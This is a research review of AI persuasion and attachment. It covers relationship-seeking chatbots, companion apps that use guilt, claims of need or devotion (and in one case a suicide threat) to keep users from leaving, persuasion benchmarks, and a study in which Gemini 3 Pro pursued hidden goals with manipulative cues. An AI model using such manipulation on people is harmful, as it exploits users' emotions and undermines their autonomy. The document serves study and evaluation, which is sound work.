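
Separation distress is how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. Reliance combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it told them. The model's manner had more effect on whether people felt understood and missed it, while the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it. The comparison is with a deliberately cold model, so the differences from an ordinary chatbot may be smaller.

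Engagement, attachment and the sense of having a friend all peaked at a relationship-seeking level of λ = 0.5 and were weaker at λ = 1, where people may have found a machine's displays of emotion off-putting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

Measures of the relationship moved in different directions over the month. The relationship-seeking model's lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Separation distress grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones, but most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People felt less understood each week. Their view of the model as a friend or a tool formed in the first week and then stayed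 about the same. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model made people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. But participants were grouped by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, so roughly a quarter would land in this group even if their ratings only fluctuated at random. The 23% alone is therefore weak evidence of dependency. The randomized comparison is more informative. About one more person in 20 showed this pattern with a relationship-seeking model than with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

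None of the reported ratings measures whether participants think the AI cares about them or is committed to them. The closest are the friend rating and the statements about feeling understood, but people can feel understood by a therapist without thinking the therapist is devoted to them. So the experiment shows that relationship-seeking behaviour creates attachment, but not how much perceived devotion it creates.

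Kirk and colleagues also collected data on whether the attachment made people easier to persuade, but they are reserving the results for a separate paper. In the policy chats, they told the model to argue for each proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. Once a week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Even with those results, it will be hard to tell whether a difference came from the relationship or from the arguments, because the steered model wrote its own arguments and a more sycophantic one may concede more.

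The paper does report one change of belief. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking model, people rated AI as 4.9 points more likely to be truly conscious, while a single session had no detectable effect. But a model that expresses emotions and claims to have had experiences is making claims about its own consciousness, so those claims, rather than any bond with the model, may have caused the change.

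### Companions that resist a goodbye

A companion app has a commercial reason to seem devoted when the user is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, claims of need or other emotional manipulation to prolong the chat. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

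To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six fixed replies, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read one of the replies, imagined they were using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it or warn others about it. The table combines the two experiments.

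| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Would quit (0–100) | Would warn others (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| "I exist solely for you", and begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

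All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The most effective one only made them curious, and it caused no detectable backlash. The reply that claimed devotion kept people for the shortest time of the five and put them off almost as much as the reply in which the chatbot, Jessie, grabbed them by the arm. It also raised ratings of whether the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 31. One participant answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". These participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and had little reason to believe it existed for them.

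The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, so staying longer didn't mean they had agreed to stay. Many wrote back just to be polite. In the researchers' mediation analysis, curiosity and anger accounted for some of the extra engagement, but guilt and enjoyment didn't.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether these tactics work better after a longer acquaintance. Among another 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked about equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. But that reply relies on curiosity, which doesn't depend on a relationship, and ten more minutes of chat does little to build one. A companion's claim to need the user might work much better on someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

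For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, begged for their love and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. The study can't show how common this behaviour is, since the researchers recruited on social media, partly by approaching people who had posted about their relationships.

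A companion that claims to need care may also influence people differently from one that seems devoted. A user who thinks the companion is devoted to them has a reason, though perhaps a bad one, to believe what it says about immigration. A claim to need care can make leaving feel cruel, but it doesn't give the user a reason to believe the companion's views.

### Attachment and belief change

These outcomes (attachment, time spent and intentions) do not show that an attached person finds an argument more convincing. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, also treats relationship-seeking and persuasion as separate capabilities. Attachment could still increase persuasion indirectly by making people stay longer and hear more arguments, even if each argument is no more convincing.

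No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned half its participants to form a relationship with an AI and then given everyone the same argument. Velez and colleagues let people use a chatbot for four weeks before it began to argue, but everyone had the same ordinary chatbot during those weeks.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report that participants in the month-long Talk2AI study mostly kept their convictions. Those who trusted language models more said the chats had changed their views more. But the researchers didn't vary trust, and people who trust AI may also be more willing to say it has influenced them.

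Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, randomized a friendly introduction of only five turns. In their study, 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with a persuasive chatbot, in most groups alongside a second chatbot, Yuu, a supposed fellow listener. In some groups, Yuu first chatted with the participant about exercise, sleep or cleaning, using empathy and stories about itself. Participants' attitudes changed most when Yuu had done this and was then persuaded. A friendly Yuu that remained unpersuaded limited the change. A bond may therefore strengthen the influence of a friend's example, but here the bond was with a fellow listener instead of the persuader, and GPT-4.1 wrote the arguments during the conversations.

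### Weeks of devotion, then one script

The missing experiment would begin with four weeks of short chats about everyday life that never mention the policy raised at the end. In one group, the chatbot would act devoted by asking unprompted about things that matter to the participant and saying it is committed to helping them. In a second group, it would remember the same facts but use them only to give practical help. In a third, it would be as warm as the devoted chatbot but show no special commitment to the participant, which would separate devotion from warmth. All three chatbots would have to be equally competent and talk for equally long.

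Before the final session, participants would rate how strongly they agree that the chatbot cares about them in particular and would put their interests first. They would also rate its warmth and competence. If the devoted version scored higher on competence too, the researchers couldn't attribute its effect to devotion alone.

In the final session, each participant's own chatbot would show a prewritten message in the same plain tone, and participants would not be able to reply. The message would make either a strong or a weak case for the policy, with the same length and number of claims in both versions. A control group would read about something unrelated. Participants would rate the policy just before and just after reading. A devoted chatbot that suddenly turned formal might seem cold, so every chatbot would introduce the message as a prepared text.

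If people rely on perceived devotion instead of scrutinizing the argument, devotion should help the weak argument more than the strong one. If it makes people listen more carefully, it should help the strong argument and might even hurt the weak one. An equal gain for both would suggest that people give a devoted speaker's words extra weight whatever the argument. An unfamiliar chatbot should deliver the message to some participants. If the devoted group also found that chatbot more convincing, the four weeks had probably raised their trust in AI generally.

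About 1,820 people completed the four weeks of the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Under the assumptions used earlier, an experiment with that many people, divided between devoted and neutral chatbots and between strong and weak arguments, could detect a 2-point average effect of devotion. It could detect a difference between devotion's effects on strong and weak arguments only if that difference was at least about 4 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 7,060 people, or about 3,530 if each person read a strong argument on one issue and a weak one on another, and their answers on the two issues varied independently. Including the warm group, the control group and the unfamiliar chatbot would each require more people.

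Ethics limits how far such an experiment could go, because it tries to make people believe that a machine is devoted to them, and some would be sad to lose it. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, a weekly debriefing, and a longer one at the end that explained the nature of relationships with AI. A devotion experiment would need at least these safeguards. It should also exclude people in a mental health crisis and forbid the chatbot to plead or claim to suffer. The policy should be minor, and the weak argument should rely on true but barely relevant facts, so that nobody leaves with false beliefs. Participants should know from the start that researchers designed the chatbot's personality and that it may try to persuade them. That warning would probably weaken the belief the experiment is meant to create, so a null result would be little evidence about the effect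 of a companion that gives no warning.

Researchers could recruit people who are already attached to an AI companion. With the users' consent and the developer's cooperation, they could randomly assign either the companion or an unfamiliar chatbot to deliver the same text. This would test much stronger bonds than researchers could ethically create. However, the companion is also familiar, and the user may have found it reliable for months, so the comparison would measure the effect of the whole relationship, not just perceived devotion.

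## What current persuasion benchmarks measure

A benchmark gives different AI models the same test so that people can compare their scores. Persuasion benchmarks differ mainly in what they score. In the tuition chat, one kind would record only whether the chatbot tried to change the participant's mind. Another would list its tactics, such as calling the participant's worries valid. A third would have a second model play the participant and check whether that model changed its stated view. A fourth would measure how far a real participant's rating moved, and a fifth whether the participant then took some action, such as signing a petition. A chatbot can score high on one of these and low on another, and a high score on any of them could come from content or from delivery.

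### Whether a model tries

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), measures only whether a model tries to persuade. It uses 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to calls for mass murder. For each statement, the model under test receives a prompt to persuade a user who disagrees. GPT-4o plays the user for three rounds, and a separate copy of GPT-4o judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Failed attempts count too, since a message that fails with one person may work on another.

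GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 conversations about clearly harmful acts, but when researchers directly asked it to help with the same acts, it refused every time. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an update from the research organization FAR.AI, reports far fewer attempts by the newer models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never made such attempts on the clearly harmful topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

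The judge seems good enough at deciding whether a message attempts to persuade. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time, and replacing it with each of four other models changed GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics only from 64% to between 56% and 65%. But it couldn't grade the strength of an attempt on a fine scale. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at one of two strengths, the judge identified the right one 86% of the time, but with 100 strengths it did so only 2% of the time. This may be partly because a model told to persuade at strength 37 may write much the same message as it would at 52.

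APE is useful for testing safeguards, but it can't show what would make a persuasion attempt succeed. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who objected to joining the terrorist group ISIS that they "rightly" cherished peaceful methods, then argued that such methods might be too weak. APE counts this as one attempt and doesn't separate the praise from the argument. It also measures obedience, since the prompt instructs the model to persuade. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that covertly tries to win a user's trust would be a different problem.

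### Which tactics a model uses

DarkBench and PersuSafety, both from 2025, measure how models behave. DarkBench sends a model single prompts and checks the replies for manipulative design patterns, including sycophancy and tricks for keeping the user engaged. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks on everyday subjects such as careers, relationships and money, and which strategies they use. Neither can show whether the tactics work, because that depends on how a person responds.

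*Spontaneous Persuasion* looked for persuasion techniques in chats where nobody had asked for persuasion. The researchers turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, telling the model to persuade in some of them. They then used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search the replies for 40 techniques. When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of 372 human comments on the same posts.

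That near-perfect rate reflects the breadth of the list of techniques more than the models' tendency to persuade. The list includes appeals to logic, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies, so a model that explains its answer counts as persuading. In the paper's opening example, a student asks for help with depression, and the model mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a depressive episode. This is relevant information, but it counts as social proof. Reddit comments may also be shorter than the models' replies, which would leave less room for any technique.

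The breakdown by technique is more useful because it gives a rough profile of a model's content and delivery. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Qwen3 relied more than the other models on positive emotion and affirmation, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. These figures don't show which part of the profile would persuade anyone.

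### Early tests by AI companies

Anthropic's 2024 test measured attitude change by having people rate their support for a claim, such as that colleges shouldn't pay student athletes, before and after reading one argument by a person or a model. Using a single message ruled out differences in speed or number of turns, but the human and AI arguments could still differ in content and style. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found two other problems with the test. Repeat participants were much more common among those who read the human arguments, and the analysis compared arguments about different claims.

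OpenAI's ChangeMyView test asked people to judge how persuasive a message was but didn't measure whether it changed their minds, so it fits none of the five kinds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticize OpenAI for rating its o1 model a medium persuasion risk mainly on such judgments, which rarely correlate with a message's actual effect. OpenAI also tested whether one model could get another to donate money (MakeMePay) or say a particular word (MakeMeSay). These tests have a clear outcome, but the money in MakeMePay is imaginary, so the model loses nothing by donating it.

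In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tracks. Some critics highlighted the change, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI planned to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations into misuse, none of which is a test. Google DeepMind, by contrast, included results from experiments with people in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro.

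### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues described those experiments in full. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants gave their view on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

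The first group chatted for at least five turns with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. The second group's model had the hidden goal but no instructions to use manipulative cues, and it was told not to deceive people or invent information. The third group turned over cards with short arguments that mostly favoured one side. Everyone then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it.

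In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could ask for advice or trade some of their bonus for a trial pack. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but didn't tell participants until the end.

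This table shows the percentage of participants who did each thing. The rows on changing sides include only people who started on the opposite side from the model or cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
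| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In policy and finance, both versions of the chatbot changed many more minds than the cards did. Their effect on actions was smaller and less consistent. They got more people to sign petitions and stake their bonus, but the differences in donations and requests for an adviser could be due to chance. In health, neither version had a detectable effect on what people did.

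Prompting the model to use manipulative cues made no detectable difference to any of the policy outcomes. The researchers had another model check the policy conversations for eight such cues, including appeals to guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when it didn't. The margin of error for changing sides was about 6 points either way, so the manipulative prompt could still have added nearly 10 points. Across all three subject areas, the two prompts differed detectably on 3 of 12 outcomes. All three concerned beliefs, and the manipulative prompt did better on each.

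Frequent cues therefore don't reliably predict success, though this isn't evidence that they are harmless or useless. The prompts also differed in more than the cues, because only one forbade the model to invent information. Some cues may even have offset others. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less successful, while those that disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more successful. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

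The cue counts are rough. The model that counted them was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on harder ones. Such errors probably don't explain a difference as large as 30.3% against 8.8%, but they might explain small differences between models.

### What the cards leave out

The cards were one-sided too, but only people in the chat groups could ask questions and get replies to their own concerns. They probably also read more text. The chatbot's advantage over the cards therefore includes the effect of interactivity. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may explain the large effects in finance, where a conversation could help people understand the technical details. A chatbot that answered questions using only the arguments on the cards would have been a better control for this purpose.

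The cards also varied in strength. The health cards, which quoted reviews from supposed users of the supplements, changed 46% of participants' minds, compared with 31% in policy and 35% in finance. The manipulative chatbot changed more minds in health (55%) than in policy (49%), so Akbulut and colleagues' conclusion that AI manipulation was least effective in health is true only relative to the cards.

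The comparison between countries has a similar problem. Participants in India differed detectably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these comparisons pooled the chat groups with the people who read cards. They show that people in India responded differently to the tasks, some of which used different policies or funds, but not whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards differed there.

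*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep the content similar while adding manipulative cues. The study gave 120 people neutral replies and replies that appealed to authority, urgency or what others think. On a "vulnerability" index from 0 to 1, replies that appealed to authority scored 0.58 and neutral ones 0.22. But the index combines compliance with trust and emotional reactions, so a high score needn't mean that people did what the model suggested. The content also wasn't fully fixed, because saying that experts recommend something adds a claim.

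### How the design and the model change the score

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured the difference with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The combined result was 0.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no clear overall difference. About 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average doesn't describe the quiz contests, health messages or political debates well.

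The researchers then tried to explain the variation by the model, the subject, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. None of these had a detectable effect alone. Together they seemed to explain 82% of the variation, but the researchers warn that 12 results are too few for this analysis. The three features also tend to vary together. All five results for GPT-3 models came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages about health, so the data include no comparison of the two formats with the same model and subject.

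The search for studies ended in May 2025, before AI beat champion debaters in text. Results can change quickly. In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found Claude 3.5 and 3.7 about as persuasive as videos by human advocates. Chen, Kalla and Le then tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The minimum wage video failed to load, so the researchers compared the chatbots' effect of 13.6 points with an adjusted estimate of 5.9 for the video, based on their earlier study.

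Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement to more capable models, which is plausible, but the conversations also changed. The chatbot typically wrote 258 or 281 words per conversation in the two earlier experiments, and 614 or 757 in the two later ones. The earlier prompts instructed it to listen, build rapport and show compassion, while the later ones either gave no advice on how to persuade or instructed it to lead with information. A speaker in a one-minute video says perhaps 150 words, so the newer chatbots may have beaten the videos partly because they could say several times as much.

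The choice of prompt also changed the ranking of models. The table shows how much the share of people who took the chatbot's side increased in the later experiment, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain. The drop is probably real, though, because GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 to 12.7 in the earlier, more precise experiment. A benchmark that used only one of these prompts could have ranked GPT-5 either first or last of the four models. Chen, Kalla and Le average the two prompts, which puts Claude first. But someone trying to persuade people would use the prompt that worked better for their model,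 and Claude and GPT-5 tie when each is scored on its better prompt.

### What each kind of test holds fixed

| What the test scores | Examples | Held fixed | Still mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model tries | APE | Topics, instruction to persuade, model that plays the user | Obedience and willingness to persuade; content and delivery |
| Which tactics it uses | DarkBench, *Spontaneous Persuasion* | Opening prompts, list of tactics | Helpful explanation and persuasion |
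| Whether a simulated listener moves | MakeMePay, *Ψ-Bench* | Listener model and its instructions | Persuader's skill and the listener model's quirks |
| Whether a real person's attitude moves | Anthropic's 2024 test, comparison with campaign videos | Issue and rating scale | Claims, length and tone, plus conversation in the video comparison |
| Whether behaviour changes | Google DeepMind's study | Decision and size of the bonus | Claims, length, tone and conversation |

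The tests with real people come closest to measuring the outcome that matters, but they don't separate the effects of content from those of delivery. Simulated listeners would make it much easier to separate the two, since a researcher could test thousands of versions of a message overnight. The results would be useful only if the simulated listeners reacted to content and delivery as people do.

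### Whether simulated listeners react as people do

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting a stranger's reaction from one post is hard, and nobody tested how well other people would do. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so they seem to share habits that people don't have.

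Some of these habits concern content. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models, which were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post. Other habits concern delivery. Words like "we" and "our" had no detectable effect on people but made replies less likely to persuade the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24%, although there were only about 60 such replies. Replies with assertive words were slightly more successful with people, and these words had no detectable effect on the models, but the two estimates were close, so this difference is less certain. Longer replies were more successful with both people and models.

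All eight models also became harder to persuade when they were told to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly judged a reply persuasive in 38% of cases as the poster and in 9% as an observer. A benchmark that used it as the listener could therefore make the same persuader look strong or weak, depending on a small difference in the instructions.

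Simulated listeners may also be more sensitive to inaccuracy than real people are. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user thought, and had models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of replies to a challenge and 8.2% of replies to an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. After a challenge, it disputed 49% of the positions that were wrong and 21% of those that were right, compared with 24% and 19% for real users. Since inaccurate claims seem to persuade people about as well as accurate ones, a test with this simulator might underestimate how persuasive a chatbot that makes things up would be. The problem depends on the simulator, since another GPT-based one and two based on Claude reacted to challenges and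 endorsements much as real users did.

Better-designed simulated listeners may help. *Ψ-Bench* gives its simulated listeners individual personalities. Moore and colleagues built a listener that updates a set of related beliefs according to the rules of probability. It scored 81 on a 100-point scale of how human its changes of opinion looked, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary simulated listener. However, a language model gave these scores, and its judgments about how people change their minds may be wrong.

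The listener can also affect how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with the manipulative prompt and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it. They attribute this to differences between real and simulated participants, but they could also prompt the model more harshly because no person would see the result. In APE, GPT-4o refused 28% of the clearly harmful requests when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

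For now, model judges seem suitable for detecting attempts to persuade and obvious tactics. Simulated listeners could help researchers choose which versions of a message to test on people, but their reactions to delivery are too unreliable to replace human testing.

### What a score would need to report

Suppose two models take the same test with real people. The figures in this table are invented.

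| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect at normal settings | 12 pp | 9 pp |
| Words per conversation | 750 | 400 |
| Claims per conversation | 35 | 18 |
| Accurate claims | 75% | 85% |
| Warmth, rated 1–7 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Certainty, rated 1–7 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Persuasive effect with a fixed interface | 9 pp | 9 pp |

Most benchmarks would report only the first row and rank model A higher. In the other rows, the two models sound about equally warm and certain, and model A's lead disappears when both have to write the same amount, so the lead seems to have come from writing more and making more claims. The first row still matters because it shows what people would experience if a company released the models without changing the settings.

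Claim counts should come with a measure of accuracy, because a model can raise its count by making up claims. Raters should judge warmth and certainty without knowing which model wrote a message. A model could do most of this rating, but people should check a sample that includes hard cases, where the judge in Google DeepMind's study did poorly.

A fixed interface would give every model the same number of replies, the same length limit and delay for each reply, and the same displayed name and introduction. The length limit could disadvantage a model that writes badly in a small space, so it would be better to test both a short and a long limit. The control group should also talk to a chatbot in the same interface, but about an unrelated topic. Reports should give each group's results separately, since a ratio like those in Google DeepMind's study can change because the control changed.

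The test would need at least two prompts, because GPT-5's rank changed so much with the prompt. Four models, two prompts and two length limits make 16 groups. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 2-point difference between any two groups would take about 880 people per group, or 14,080 people plus a control group. Chen, Kalla and Le recruited more people than that for their two experiments.

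## Which factors count as dangerous capability and which as interface artifact

In the hypothetical comparison of two models, model A's lead disappeared once both had to write the same amount. A safety evaluator would still have to decide whether that lead makes model A more dangerous.

A measured effect can come from what the model can do, how its developer trained it to behave, how a product presents it, or how researchers ran the study. In the tuition chat, the model's capability let it make a relevant claim about Texas. It probably called the participant's worries valid because of its training. The speed of the replies depended on the software around the model. The participant may have read the whole chat only because they were being paid.

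The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, divides the sources of risk in nearly the same way. It lists the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" under capabilities, a tendency to produce misinformation under propensities, and rapid inference (fast replies) under affordances, the conditions in which people use a model. It has no category for factors that come from a study's design, because it covers the risks of models, not errors in measuring them.

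### Five tests

Changing the interface is the most direct test for an artifact. If an effect disappears when researchers alter the delay, the length limit or the displayed name, the effect came from the product or the study. Comparing older and newer models in the same interface shows whether an effect grows with ability.

Three more tests concern how dangerous a factor is rather than where it comes from. First, a feature matters if a misuser can switch it on with one sentence of instructions, even if the model never shows it by default. Second, if an effect bypasses reasoning, people can't protect themselves by thinking harder. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics (2024)* describes people who reflect on a decision influenced this way and realize they can't understand their own motives. Third, an effect that appears only when people are paid to keep reading is weak evidence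 about elections.

An effect can therefore be an interface artifact and still be dangerous. The table applies the tests to seven factors.

| Factor | Survives a change of interface? | Can a misuser switch it on? | Grows with better models? | Bypasses reasoning? | Seen outside paid studies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim production | Partly; length limits remove claims | Yes, with one instruction | Probably | Unclear; the number may be a cue | Unknown |
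| Speed | No | Yes; it is usually on already | Little; replies are already near-instant | Unclear | Unknown |
| Warmth | Effect may depend on personal context | Yes, with erratic results | Unclear | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Confidence | Probably; it is in the wording | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if unrelated to accuracy | Unknown |
| Persistence | Refusing to concede does; repeated contact doesn't | Yes | Perhaps; GPT-5 never conceded | Repetition can | About 1 point in near-ordinary use |
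| Speaker label | No | Yes, by lying | No sign of it | If the label is false | Unknown |
| Devotion | Probably not, without memory | Yes, but it may take weeks | Unclear | Probably, if the belief is false | Attachment yes, persuasion unknown |

The last column is nearly empty, and several other entries are guesses from one or two experiments. The entry for the speaker label now has better support than the experiments on conspiracy theories provided. In the first study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, with 5,198 participants across all groups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for lower tuition, identifying itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human. It moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The difference between the two versions was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.065, so the label probably changed the effect by less than a fifth on this issue.

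### Two hard cases: speed and attachment

Changing the interface to limit an AI to a debater's speed and message length removed its whole lead over coached debaters, the best human persuaders. The AI still kept about 70% of its persuasive effect, measured against no persuasion at all.

Dismissing the lead as an artifact would still be misleading, because ordinary chatbots reply in seconds. The Code tells developers to test a model under its expected conditions of use and to draw out as much capability as a relevant misuser could. It mentions adjusting rate limits as part of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests at the "highest-capability tier of system settings" for the risks that OpenAI tracks. A test run only at human speed would fall short of both standards.

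A delay also doesn't limit the number of conversations. A slowed-down model can still talk to thousands of people at once, while there are few champion debaters and each can manage only a few chats at a time. And a delay works only if the developer controls the interface. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the delay, and in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a reward model made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

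Attachment depends on the product even more than speed does, because it requires memory and a reason for the user to come back. But a ten-minute experiment can't measure its effects over months. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that effects that look limited in one exchange can compound over time.

How far they compound depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose a companion moves someone's opinion by g points a week, and a share f of the accumulated change fades each week. The total levels off when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, at

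g/f

Two follow-up surveys give a rough estimate of f. In the tuition study, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 of a scale point in five weeks, a loss of about 11% a week. In the contest between AI and expert humans, the effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points in five to ten months, a loss of about 6% a week if the average gap was seven months. At these rates, the total would level off at 9 to 16 times the weekly gain. A companion that moved someone a tenth of a point a week would never move them much more than 1.5 points, while one that moved them half a point a week could move them 5 to 8 points.

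These rates come from single conversations with a stranger. Change might fade more slowly if the person trusts the companion or acts on the new opinion, for example by joining a group that shares it. Nobody has measured g or f for an AI companion, so the calculation mainly shows which numbers a long study would need to find.

### Judging by outcome

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An amendment in July 2026 raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten and did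 not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

The ban's definition sets a condition on technique as well as outcomes, so a chatbot that caused great harm with honest, open arguments would probably fall outside it. Akbulut and colleagues describe the definition as based mainly on outcomes, which is a little too simple.

Judging by outcome has an advantage: a court need not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of their delivery. If an AI companion deceives a lonely user into handing over their savings, the harm is clear enough. Slow harm can also count, since *Recital 29* of the Act includes harms that may be "accumulated over time".

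The approach also allows honest persuasion. The European Commission's guidelines, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarizes them, treat persuasion as lawful if it appeals to reason and emotions but explains the system's objectives and how it works. The tuition chatbot stated its purpose at the start, so it would probably qualify. The chatbot that covertly argued about basic income would not, but it would probably still not be banned, since a few remarks on the subject are unlikely to cause significant harm.

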